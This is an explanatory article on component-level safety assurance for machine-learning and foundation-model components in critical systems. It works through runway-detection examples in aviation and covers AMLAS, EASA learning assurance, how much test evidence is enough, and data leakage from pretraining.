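# Assuring foundation models and generative AI as parts of critical systems

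## What are component-level assurance and foundation models?

Component-level assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that one component of a critical system is safe enough for its role in that system. A critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause severe damage, such as an aircraft, a car or a medical device. A component is a part with its own requirements and interfaces. The components discussed here contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A foundation model is a large model that its makers pretrain on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks.

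Component-level assurance fits foundation models poorly because assurance starts from a specific use, which a foundation model does not have when it is built. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 calls for an argument that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes that wording and defines a general-purpose model as one whose makers did not explicitly consider the final system it would be part of.

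### From a hazard to a requirement on one component

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident. For example, if an aircraft uses a forward-facing camera to work out its position relative to the runway, one hazard is that it descends towards a point off the runway while its guidance shows it on course. A neural network inside the guidance system receives an image and returns positions in that image. It has no output for "off course", so engineers have to translate the hazard into a safety requirement, which is a testable condition on the network's output.

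Component-level assurance starts from a tolerable failure rate for the whole system. For large passenger aircraft, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026). That is at most one per billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Test flights can't demonstrate a rate that low, so engineers divide the allowance among the system's parts and argue that each part stays within its share.

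Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safety assessment sets a limit for the off-course hazard of one approach in ten million. The aircraft also has satellite navigation, and a cross-check between the two sources misses one in a thousand misleading camera positions. The camera-based chain may then produce a misleading position on at most one approach in ten thousand, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. Engineers give half of that allowance to the camera and the conventional software, which leaves the neural network one approach in 20,000.

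"Misleading" still has to be defined in pixels. Valentin and colleagues note that, on a typical approach, errors above two pixels in the position of a runway corner can shift the aircraft's computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. The requirement on the network might therefore be that, within the declared operating conditions, the detector may on at most one approach in 20,000 place a runway corner more than two pixels from its true position for longer than one second without marking its output as unreliable.

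The one-in-a-thousand figure is the weakest number in this derivation. It has to be the cross-check's miss rate on exactly those approaches where the camera chain is wrong. If both sources rely on the same database and it holds a wrong runway coordinate, both can err in the same direction, and the cross-check will not detect this common-cause failure.

The requirement is also defined per approach, while test results are measured per image. At 70 metres per second and ten images per second (invented figures again), the flight from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway produces about 800 images, and 20,000 such approaches produce about 16 million. Neighbouring images look alike and errors on them tend to occur together, so multiplication can't convert the percentage of correct test images into a rate per approach.

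The assurance level determines how much evidence engineers must provide, and it is based on how severe a failure could be. Civil aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a machine-learning system aimed at level C. The same network can fall under different levels in different aircraft. A corner detector that only draws an overlay for a pilot who can see the runway needs less evidence than one that steers an automatic landing.

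The "declared operating conditions" in the requirement are the operational design domain, or ODD. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) define an ODD numerically in *LARD 2.0*, a public collection of labelled runway images. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the landing threshold, within 3° of the centreline, on a vertical path between 1.8° and 5.2°. It may bank by up to 30° beyond 4,500 metres, and by no more than 10° in the last 2,500 metres. The weather is good and the runway has standard threshold markings. A component's ODD can be narrower than the conditions in which the whole aircraft operates, so the two need separate definitions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes both definitions central to its approach but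 gives developers no further guidance on writing them.

An ODD is part of a wider agreement between a component and its surroundings. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend dividing this agreement into assumptions the component may make, such as those about sensor quality, environment and delay, and properties its outputs should have, including how it expresses uncertainty and how fast it responds. They add that the agreement guarantees nothing by itself, since someone still has to show that the component satisfies it.

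Engineers show this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or component meets a stated claim in a stated context. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. For the runway network, the top claim would be that it meets the one-in-20,000 requirement. The supporting claims would be that the requirement follows from the hazard, that the training images cover the ODD, that the finished network meets the requirement on images its developers never saw, and that the version on board behaves like the version on the test bench. AMLAS, from the University of York, and EASA's learning assurance are two methods for collecting evidence for claims like these.

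British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed, often after disasters of their own. The practice has critics, and Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking and that people adopt it largely because it looks sensible. Even so, machine-learning teams tend to fall back on a score on held-out data, which is plainly weaker. Valentin and colleagues cite DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which treats testing as only one part of verification because tests cannot show the absence of errors. This limitation is more serious for a neural network, which can score well at finding runways either through a sound method or by relying on an accidental regularity in the images. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about whole systems, that a model's strong benchmark result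 does not establish that the system around it behaves correctly or fails safely.

### From supervised learning to foundation models

Most of the models that engineers have tried to assure so far come from supervised learning. Developers collect inputs together with the right answers, called labels. For the runway network an input *x* is a photograph, and its label *y* gives the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. The network is a function *f* with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and training looks for values of θ that make the average error small over *n* labelled examples:

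$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *L* measures how far an answer is from its label. If θ starts from random values, the finished network's behavior on runways comes from those *n* examples and the team's design choices, all of which the team can list.

Pretraining adds an earlier stage of training on other data, usually without the final task in mind. In vision this stage is often self-supervised, so the training target comes from the images themselves and nobody has to label them. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cuts each image into two large and eight small crops. One part of the training objective pushes the network to produce similar outputs for crops of the same image, and another has it reconstruct features of hidden patches. The team started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and automatically selected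 1,689 million of them, which form the largest named part of the training mix. The largest network has 6.7 billion parameters, and because few devices could run it, the team trained smaller networks to imitate it.

A pretrained network like this, called the backbone, turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers that describe what is where. A small task-specific part called the head turns those features into an answer, such as the location of a runway. Developers can leave the backbone frozen and train only the head, or they can fine-tune the backbone, which means continuing to train its parameters on data for the new task. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts both the DINO family and CLIP as vision foundation models. DINO models learn from images alone, while CLIP learns from images paired with text.

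Valentin and colleagues built a runway-corner network this way, and its proportions are instructive. They took DINOv2-S, a small member of an earlier generation of the DINO family. It divides an image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and describes each patch *p* by a vector of 384 numbers, *z*ₚ. For each corner *k* the head has one weight vector *w*ₖ, also of length 384. The product of the two vectors gives every patch a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights α that add up to one, and the predicted corner is the weighted average of the patch centres *c*ₚ:

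$$(\hat u_k, \hat v_k) = \sum_{p} \alpha_{pk}\, c_p, \qquad \alpha_{pk} = \mathrm{softmax}_p\big(w_k^{\top} z_p\big)$$

The head has only 1,536 parameters, 384 for each of the four corners. The team deliberately made it too small to do much computation, so most of the processing needed to find the runway must happen in the backbone. The backbone had been pretrained on 142 million images, more than a thousand for every runway image in the project. Fine-tuning then updated its parameters at a tenth of the head's learning rate.

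Pretraining paid off. On the training images the pretrained network and an identical one trained from random values did about equally well, with mean errors of 1.6 and 1.7 pixels. On test images the pretrained network had a median error of 1.9 pixels against 3.2, and a mean of 4.4 against 7.4, although the other network had trained for twice as many epochs. The whole benefit appeared on unfamiliar images, which is where a safety engineer wants it. (A median of 1.9 also means that nearly half of the test images had a larger error, so this is a demonstration and a long way from the requirement sketched above.)

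Adapting a foundation model does not always require changing its parameters. In prompting, the user includes instructions or examples in the model's input, so the same model can summarise, translate or answer questions. Prompting is the usual way to direct large language models. These are also generative models, which produce new content such as text, images or video. Some foundation models are not generative; DINOv3, for example, does not generate images. A generative model that produces only runway images is too narrow to be a foundation model.

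### Two roles for a foundation model

A foundation model can be part of the component, in which case it runs on board and its errors reach the rest of the system directly. It can also be used only in the laboratory, to produce data for training or testing a different component. Its errors then reach the aircraft indirectly, when the other component learns from flawed data or engineers trust a misleading test result.

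Both roles are common in research on self-driving cars. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in almost the same way. It covers models inside the vehicle that interpret the scene, plan a route, choose actions, or do all of these in a single network. On the development side, it describes systems such as ChatScene, in which a language model turns a written description of a dangerous situation into code that builds the scene in a simulator. A project can use the same model in both roles, and a blind spot in the component may then recur in the data meant to expose it.

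Using language models to write a system's code or safety documents is a different question from assuring a model that is part of the system. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes one such use, turning informal requirements into formal specifications.

### A runway detector in three versions

The runway network can serve as a realistic running example. *LARD* (2023), which introduced the first edition of the runway image collection, mentions camera-based landing work at Airbus and at Daedalean, which published research reports with EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. EASA also includes visual landing guidance among the use cases in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. Failure rates and data quantities in the example are invented unless they are attributed to a named work.

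Component-level assurance first requires defining the component's boundary. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a design in which a camera driver delivers images, a neural network finds the runway corners, and conventional software computes the aircraft's position from the corners and the camera's calibration. Only the second step uses machine learning. Bougacha and colleagues divide that step into one stage that draws a box around the runway and another that finds the corners inside the box. In the running example, a single component takes an image and returns four corners and a confidence value.

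The **small-network detector** has a few million parameters, which start from random values. Its developers train it on 200,000 photographs from test flights, with corners marked and checked by a person, and reserve a further set of airports for the final test. Public research has no exact equivalent. The roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 are carefully labelled, and Bougacha and colleagues reserve about half of the airports for testing, but satellite-image viewers and flight simulators rendered every image. The image source matters because a model they trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on images from the other four sources.

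The **backbone detector** has the same function, requirement, photographs and test, but its features come from a pretrained backbone, as in the network of Valentin and colleagues. Somebody else chose the pretraining images, for reasons unrelated to landing.

The **generated-data detector** is the small network again, except that an image generator supplied 40,000 of the training pictures, or part of the test set, to cover conditions that were rare in the test flights, such as low sun on a wet runway. No camera recorded these scenes, and their labels describe what the generator was supposed to draw.

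All three detectors have to meet the one-in-20,000 requirement, because the hazard doesn't depend on how the detector was built. The developers of the small-network detector can offer a record of where every training image came from, an argument that the images cover the ODD, and results on airports not used in development. The central question is which of this evidence still holds for the backbone and generated-data detectors, and what could replace the evidence that doesn't.

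### An assistant that writes text

Corner positions are easy to test because each has one right answer and the error can be measured in pixels. Many foundation models produce text, so the second example is an assistant that summarises notices to pilots. Crews read these notices before a flight to learn of closed runways, broken lights or new cranes near the approach path. A briefing might contain 60 notices, of which four affect the flight. The assistant is a large language model with a fixed prompt, and its developers did no training themselves. EASA's Issue 02 leaves models of this type to later editions.

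The hazard is that a crew plans to land on a closed runway because the summary omitted or misstated the closure. Much as before, the requirement is that the summary omits or misstates a closure affecting the planned flight in at most one briefing in 100,000 (again an invented figure). Failures are hard to count because similarity in wording doesn't show whether a summary is correct. "Runway 09 closed until noon" and "runway 09 available from noon" share few words but mean the same thing. "Runway 09 closed from noon" differs from the first by one word, but a crew relying on it could plan to land in the morning, when the runway is closed.

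## How is a narrow supervised component assured?

The existing assurance methods were designed for components like the small-network detector, which does one job and was trained only on images its developers chose. They include AMLAS, EASA's learning assurance and a draft aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324. All three trace a component from the hazard to its installation. AMLAS is the easiest to follow because its guidance sets out what each stage has to produce.

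### AMLAS in six stages

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide an argument template for each stage. The team fills in the blanks with its own component, requirements and results, and the completed templates together form the component's safety case. The process yields 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case of this kind for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. For the runway detector, the stages would come out roughly like this:

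| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the declared environment | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the aircraft, the camera and the approach | The one-in-20,000 requirement |
| 2. Safety requirements | The limits set for the network express that requirement correctly | Expert review; simulated approaches with errors of the permitted size | Limits in pixels and seconds, with the conditions in which they apply |
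| 3. Data management | The images are good enough for training and testing | Checks of the images against written data requirements | Three separate image sets and a log of how the team made them |
| 4. Model learning | The team developed the network in an adequate way | Development log; internal test results | One selected network |
| 5. Model verification | The network meets each limit on images its developers never saw | Tests on the reserved airports; mathematical proofs where possible | Verification results and log |
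| 6. Deployment | The detector still meets its requirement on board, and goes on meeting it | Tests on the flight computer, in simulation and in flight | Integration results; a log of expected errors |

The scoping template contains an explicit assumption that the system's own safety process derived the component's requirements correctly. In the runway example, the weakest number is the cross-check's miss rate, and this assumption places it outside the detector's safety case, so somebody has to defend it in the safety case for the whole aircraft. The landing system could therefore be unsafe even if the detector's safety case had no flaws.

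In the second stage, the team turns the requirement into limits it can test on a network. Hawkins and colleagues require at least two types, performance and robustness. Performance is a measured quantity, such as error in pixels, and robustness means that performance holds up when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. For the runway detector, the performance limit would be the two-pixel requirement, with its one second converted into ten consecutive images. The robustness limit would require the same result at every sun angle, haze level and runway surface in the ODD.

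This translation can lose information. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The detector must detect a sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The paper then replaces all three limits with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors combines misses, false alarms and the overlap between predicted and true boxes. A detector could reach 0.90 and still break one of the original limits, for instance if it raised too many false alarms but missed very few signs. The paper does require a justification that the score implies the three limits, and the 2021 guidance warns against relying on a single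 measure. The pixel limit for the runway is easier to defend, because engineers can calculate how far a given pixel error shifts the aircraft's computed position.

For the third stage, Hawkins and colleagues name four properties that data should have. Relevance would mean that the runway photographs come from a camera mounted as it will be on the aircraft, and completeness that they cover the whole ODD. Balance would mean that they include enough examples of rare conditions. Accuracy mostly concerns labels, and errors in them can matter a good deal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. If the tolerance is two pixels, a label that is one pixel off uses up half of it.

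During model learning, the team records why it chose the type of network, settings and training procedure. It usually trains many candidates, and several may meet the limits. Paterson and colleagues would choose among them by weighing missed signs against false alarms, a decision that depends on what the car does in each case. In the fifth stage, verification, people outside the development team check the model.

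For deployment, Hawkins and colleagues want the team to predict which errors the network will make and to design the system to tolerate them. For example, if the network loses track of a pedestrian for a few frames, the system should treat the pedestrian as probably still there. The system also has to check in service that the assumptions behind the tests still hold. If the developers assumed daylight, the aircraft needs a way to detect that it is getting dark and respond safely.

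### Why there are three sets of data

Developers fit candidate networks to the development data and compare them on separate internal test data, because a network can memorise its training images. They do not see the verification data until they consider one network ready for release. The need to keep the verification data separate from the internal test data is easier to see with numbers.

Suppose a team trains 50 networks, each of which fails on 1% of all runway images, and tests each one on the same 1,000 images. The networks will show ten failures on average, but if their errors are unrelated, there is a 77% chance that the best one shows four or fewer. The team would naturally pick that network and conclude that it fails on 0.4% of images or less. That estimate is too low, even though no network saw a test image in training, because the team used the same results to choose the network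 and to estimate its failure rate. Only fresh images can give an unbiased estimate for the chosen network.

Hawkins and colleagues add a reason, specific to machine learning, to hide verification data from developers. If developers learn that the network fails on a particular image, they can find a version that handles that image without fixing the general weakness behind the failure. So the verification team should hide the failing images too. When verification fails, the developers still need some information to make improvements, and the team can reasonably tell them, for example, that the network struggles with low sun. Once the developers have seen the images, those images belong in the development data, and the verification team needs new ones.

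The runway developers reserve whole airports for the same purpose. If they split their photographs at random, two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart could end up in different sets, and the final test would largely repeat the training.

### The two aviation methods

Werner and colleagues summarise EASA's definition of learning assurance as all the actions needed to ensure, with sufficient confidence, that developers find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required. Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V, working down the left side from aircraft requirements to code and up the right side from code tests to aircraft tests. EASA arranges the learning assurance actions in a W, which adds a V for the learning steps. The team sets requirements for the component, prepares the data, plans and carries out the training, and verifies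 the trained model. It then converts the model into the form that will run on board and verifies it again. Independent checks of the data and the learning process follow, then a check against the original requirements.

The second verification matters because conversion can change the network's outputs. A network may train with 32-bit numbers and run on board with 16-bit ones to save time and memory. If that shifts some predicted corners by half a pixel, a network that met the two-pixel limit on the test bench may exceed it in the aircraft.

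The ARP6983 workflow is very similar. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes an industry team that followed an interim version of the standard while building a camera-based detector for intruding drones. Experts first wrote operational scenarios, such as a 50-centimetre drone approaching at 1 metre per second from 450 metres away, over a town, on a clear winter afternoon. The team used these scenarios to derive the system's ODD, with ranges for drone size, type of area, time of day and light. It then translated this into an ODD for the component, in terms that apply to images, such as mean brightness and the drone's position in the picture.

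This translation helped the team find a flaw in its data. The component's ODD required drones to appear evenly across the image, but in the original data set 70% of them were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on those images might have learned that drones are found in the middle, and missed one entering from the side. The team surrounded each picture with background images and cut out windows at random positions, so that the drones were spread across the frame. Together with other alterations, this more than tripled the size of the data set. The runway detector could easily have the same problem. Test pilots fly good approaches, so the runway will be near the centre of most photographs, and the training data will have the fewest examples of the off-course approaches that the requirement is about.

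Belcaid and colleagues split their data into training, validation and test sets only after this step. Splitting first is safer, because a later split has to keep all windows cut from the same photograph in the same set. Otherwise, the test set will contain drones the network was trained on.

Once the data are ready, developers design the model, describe it precisely enough for programmers to implement, and then implement it. Belcaid and colleagues go into more detail here than AMLAS does. Their network had to find drones in the outermost zone within 50 milliseconds, so they tried 16-bit versions of it and a faster routine for matrix multiplication.

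All three methods start from the system and its hazards, derive data requirements from a description of the operating conditions, keep a final test separate, and check the model again on its target hardware. They differ most clearly in what the team delivers at the end. AMLAS requires an argument, and a reviewer can challenge any step of it. EASA and the draft standard set objectives, and the applicant shows compliance with each one, as in conventional aviation software. Objectives are easier to audit, but someone must still judge whether meeting all of them makes the component safe. The AMLAS argument records that judgement, but AMLAS is less specific about how much evidence is enough at each assurance level, whereas EASA varies its objectives with the risk.

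EASA uses "operational domain" for what car makers call a vehicle's ODD, and reserves "ODD" for the machine-learning component. It expects applicants, where possible, to trace each parameter of the component's ODD to the operational domain.

### Completeness, robustness and generalisation

EASA's objectives state what an applicant has to show. EASA planned to draw on several sources for ways to show it, including MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a European research project whose subjects include data completeness, robustness and generalisation. The York guidance and its worked example illustrate why these three subjects needed a research project.

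A complete dataset is hard to collect because the number of combinations of conditions multiplies with each feature considered. Paterson and colleagues describe the conditions for their stop-sign detector with six features: four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare angles, three light levels, three degrees of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. They want images for every viable combination, of which there are up to 1,728. An example in the 2021 guidance, with 43 types of road sign, has 16,856 combinations. No team will collect images for all of these, and a single image of a combination is weak evidence that the network copes with it. Hawkins and colleagues accept that gaps will remain, and ask the team to identify them systematically and explain why each one is tolerable. That is reasonable, but the explanation rests on expert judgement about how the network behaves between the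 tested points.

It is difficult to prove a robustness property that matters in operation. Formal verification can establish that no change of up to 0.06 in the pixel values will alter a network's answer on one particular image. Hawkins and colleagues remark that this is little guide to how the network will perform in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest a tool called DeepCert, which models a real disturbance such as fog and finds the density at which the detector breaks its limit. The team then has to show that fog in service stays below that density. The proof still covers only the images in the verification set, and methods of this type don't yet scale to the size of many industrial networks. The networks in the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, a well-known success, take five numbers as input, whereas a frame from a high-definition camera has about six million.

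Generalisation is a network's good performance on inputs that were not used to develop it. Engineers mostly measure it by testing, so they need to know how much a given number of tests can show.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the runway detector completes *n* test approaches without a failure. If its true failure rate per approach is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

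$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. A bound of one in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the runway detector's bound of one in 20,000 requires about 60,000. A test aircraft flying 20 approaches a day would take more than eight years to complete them. A single failure would raise the detector's total to about 95,000, because the bound is then roughly 4.7/*n*.

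The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector whose true rate is above the bound would pass with a clean record less than one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that this particular detector is safe. It also applies only to a single attempt, so if a team submits ten detectors in turn, all exactly at the unacceptable rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Images from the same approach are far from independent. At 800 images per approach, a verification set of 200,000 images contains only 250 approaches. Treating every image as an independent test gives a bound of about one in 67,000 per image, but counting each approach as one test gives a bound of 1.2%, or one approach in 84. Even the approaches may not be fully independent if many of them took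 place at the same airport on the same afternoon.

The tests also have to be **representative**, which means that conditions occur in them as often as they do in service. This conflicts with good verification practice. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult cases and to be collected by people who are trying to make the network fail. Such data help to find faults but don't directly give a failure rate. Passing every test on harder-than-average approaches is reassuring if they are harder in every way that matters, but a set with many foggy approaches may include none with low sun. One solution is to keep two sets, one for finding faults and one drawn at random from ordinary operations. Another is to bound the failure rate for each condition separately and weight the results by how common each condition is, which requires evidence for the weights.

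Someone also has to **notice every failure**. If the checkers miss a third of failures, a clean record needs 90,000 tests instead of 60,000. Failures can be missed even with something as concrete as runway corners. Some runways have a displaced threshold, where the landing zone begins some way beyond the start of the paved surface. If the people who labelled the images marked the start of the paved surface in both the training and the test data, the network will learn their mistake and the test will count it as correct.

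Finally, all the tests have to be on **the same detector**. If the team retrains the network after 40,000 clean approaches, strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. Some of the earlier results might still count if the team can show that the new version behaves like the old one, but the formula can't be used to show that.

Because of these conditions, a safety case for even a simple detector doesn't rest on testing alone. Most teams would need simulation to cover 60,000 approaches, and they would then have to show that the simulator is representative.

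### A full case: the Runway Sign Classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier* describes a system that finds and reads the signs beside runways and taxiways in images from a forward-facing camera. Its developers, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, say it would need level D if it only showed signs to the pilots, level C if it warned the crew or braked automatically when the aircraft was about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance, and level A or B if it were used for fully autonomous taxiing. An earlier study covered the level D version, and this one covers the level C version.

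The developers treated the data as the software's high-level requirements, since the data determine what the network does. They required the images to cover three American airports, four types of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged every image with the requirements it met, and a tool tabulated how many images met each one. One table lists 552 images, including 48 with snow and 96 with fog. The four weather tags add up to only 480, so either 72 images have no weather tag or the table is incomplete. An outsider can spot this discrepancy, which is a strength of the method.

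The list of conditions allows 1,296 combinations, but that table has only 552 images. The images can therefore cover each requirement individually, but not every combination. Even if all 552 had been independent tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 0.54% per image.

To reach level C, the developers ran a small, fast detector called YOLOv2 alongside a larger two-stage detector called Faster R-CNN. Different people built the two networks, in different programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A safety monitor compares their outputs and marks the result as invalid if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if their boxes overlap too little. The developers argue that each network then needs to meet only level D for the system to reach level C.

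They counted 23 objectives that level C adds to level D in the conventional software standards. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network itself instead of the final code, and relied on the architecture for the remaining five. Those five include tracing each element of the design back to a requirement and measuring how much of the software the tests exercise. Neither works well for a neural network, because no particular weight can be matched to a requirement such as finding the edge of a sign, and code coverage reveals little about what the network has learned.

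The Faster R-CNN network reached an average precision of 100% on its test set, but the monitor's threshold is more informative for a safety argument. The developers measured overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and set the minimum at 0.32. Two boxes of equal size would pass if they shared slightly less than half of their area. The developers chose this value to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. That is a sensible operational goal, but meeting it doesn't show how many wrong answers the monitor accepts.

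The architectural argument matters most where direct evidence is missing, and it depends on the two networks not making the same mistake on the same image. The developers worked hard to prevent shared mistakes, and separate data sets are more than many projects manage. But both data sets follow the same list of conditions, which includes dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk but not night. If the aircraft taxis after dark, both networks will face unfamiliar conditions at once. All the images also come from simulators, so the networks' performance with a real camera at a real airport has yet to be shown. The study shows convincingly that a team can work through the existing software objectives for a neural network and say openly which ones it can't meet directly. It is weaker evidence that the finished system is safe enough to brake an aircraft.

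### What all three methods take for granted

AMLAS, learning assurance and the ARP6983 workflow all assume a bounded task, known data, a controlled training process, a checkable output and a fixed model. The small-network detector meets these five assumptions so easily that its developers might not think to write them down.

The task has to be bounded before anyone can derive requirements. The runway detector's whole task, including its ODD, fits on a page. Paterson and colleagues restrict AMLAS accordingly. They note that they are mainly concerned with traditional components, such as networks that classify images, and not with generative models such as large language models. (A variant called AMLAS-RL covers reinforcement learning.)

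When the training data is known, the team can list what the network learned from and compare it with the ODD. Belcaid and colleagues had the training images and knew where each drone was, so they could discover that the drones were all in the middle of the frame. Without the images, they could still have tested drones at the edge, but only if somebody had thought to do so.

A team can write the development log, with a reason for each decision, because it controls training. The assumption that it has this control can be relaxed somewhat. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues allow the team to start from the weights of a network used in an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. To judge that argument, a reviewer needs to know how the truck's network was made.

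An output is checkable if somebody can decide, for each test, whether the answer was right. The calculations above all depend on this, because nobody can count failures without it.

The last assumption, that the model stays fixed, has attracted the most criticism. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, object that AMLAS focuses on development and doesn't fully deal with models that learn or adapt in operation. They also find it largely manual, with little software to manage the evidence or assemble the safety case, and consider the evidence expensive to produce. One of them works at Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, and the team proposes a framework of its own. The first objection is partly unfair, because the deployment stage requires monitoring in service and Hawkins and colleagues want teams to repeat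 that stage for every update. But they refer the reader to other guidance for the claim that the component stays safe throughout its operation.

The objection about manual work is harder to answer because it grows stronger the more often the component changes. Each time the team retrains the runway detector, it has to revise the development log, repeat the internal tests and the verification, and integrate the new network. It may also need new verification images. This is a large but manageable job once a year. If a new version arrived every month, a team working by hand would probably still be checking one version when the next arrived.

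## What changes when the component contains a pretrained model?

The backbone detector differs from the small-network detector in its pretrained backbone, which another organisation trained on images the runway team did not choose. The evidence about the task stays almost the same, but the team loses much of the evidence about where the network's behaviour comes from, so it has to rely more heavily on testing.

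### Requirements

The one-in-20,000 limit, the two-pixel tolerance and the robustness limits for sun angle, haze and runway surface all stay as they were.

In Issue 02's section on reused models, EASA also asks applicants at this stage to compare the reused model's intended behaviour and ODD with those of the new component. They should also identify and deactivate any functions of the model that the component won't use. A backbone such as DINOv2 gives them little to compare, because it has no purpose more specific than producing useful features and nobody declared an ODD for it. Deactivation is also hard to interpret. The team can leave out the heads that other people use to estimate depth or outline objects, but the same 384 numbers per patch serve all these tasks, and the backbone has no separate part for recognising dogs, for example, that an engineer could switch off.

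### Pretraining data

All the checks on the team's own photographs still apply, so the team can show that the 200,000 images cover the ODD and that a person verified the corners. But it can't account in the same way for the images used to pretrain the backbone. EASA expects each data set to be unambiguously traceable to its sources and every operation on the data to be reproducible, and for some backbones the supplier hasn't disclosed the pretraining data.

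A published list would still be too long for one person to check. A reviewer who looked at one image per second, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would need about 270 years to see DINOv3's 1,689 million selected images. Sampling is quicker but reveals little about rare content. If the reviewer inspects 3,000 random images and finds no tampering, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of tampered images is 0.1%, which still allows about 1.7 million of them.

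Unlike random starting values, pretrained values may contain a good deal of information about what runways look like, some of it wrong, so their origin can matter. If a backbone is only a better starting point, the runway photographs and the final test should be enough, as they are for the small network. EASA's description of transfer learning fits that case: early layers detect edges and colours, which are not specific to any task, and the final layers learn the task itself. But in the runway network of Valentin and colleagues, the backbone does most of the runway detection.

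The team can't fully replace the missing account of the pretraining data, but it can prefer a backbone with open data, which others can at least search. It can also claim less, arguing that its own data, rather than all the data, were adequate and that the finished network passed tests the pretraining could not have influenced. The claim about the tests needs its own evidence.

### Test images that the backbone may have seen

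A network can perform better on images from its pretraining data than on new ones, even if pretraining didn't use their labels. EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the training and validation sets, but a team that doesn't have the pretraining data can't check whether the test set overlaps with it.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model's developers considered removing duplicates of test images before training. They measured the overlap afterwards instead, because every new test set would otherwise have required an expensive retraining. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, note that this check found overlaps of up to 21.5%. They independently searched 20 parts of seven well-known image collections, using CLIP to convert each image into a list of numbers and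 then looking for its nearest neighbours. They counted a similarity of at least 0.98 as an identical copy and 0.95 to 0.98 as a near-identical one. Identical copies mostly made up less than 3% of a test set and near-identical ones up to 7%, with a maximum of 10% in total. These figures may be too low, because in a trial with known copies the search found every unaltered image but only 16% of those they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed.

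Leakage usually raised scores, though it lowered some where the two collections labelled the same image differently. It may also have made pretrained models look more robust than they are. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP did well on older test sets of unusual photographs but not on new ones, and attributes part of the difference to pretraining images similar to those in the older sets.

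Teams without access to a model's pretraining data have used substitutes to check for leakage. *KAFA* (2023), which describes a CLIP-based system for interpreting advertisements, searched a public collection of similar size for near-copies of 100 test images, found none, and concluded that leakage was unlikely. By the zero-failure formula, this result still allows an overlap of about 3%, and it applies only to the collection searched, which is not the one CLIP was trained on. When the training data are open, they can be checked directly, as in *FineVision* (2025), which compared its whole training collection with the images of 66 public test sets. Its developers released the method and the precomputed test-set features.

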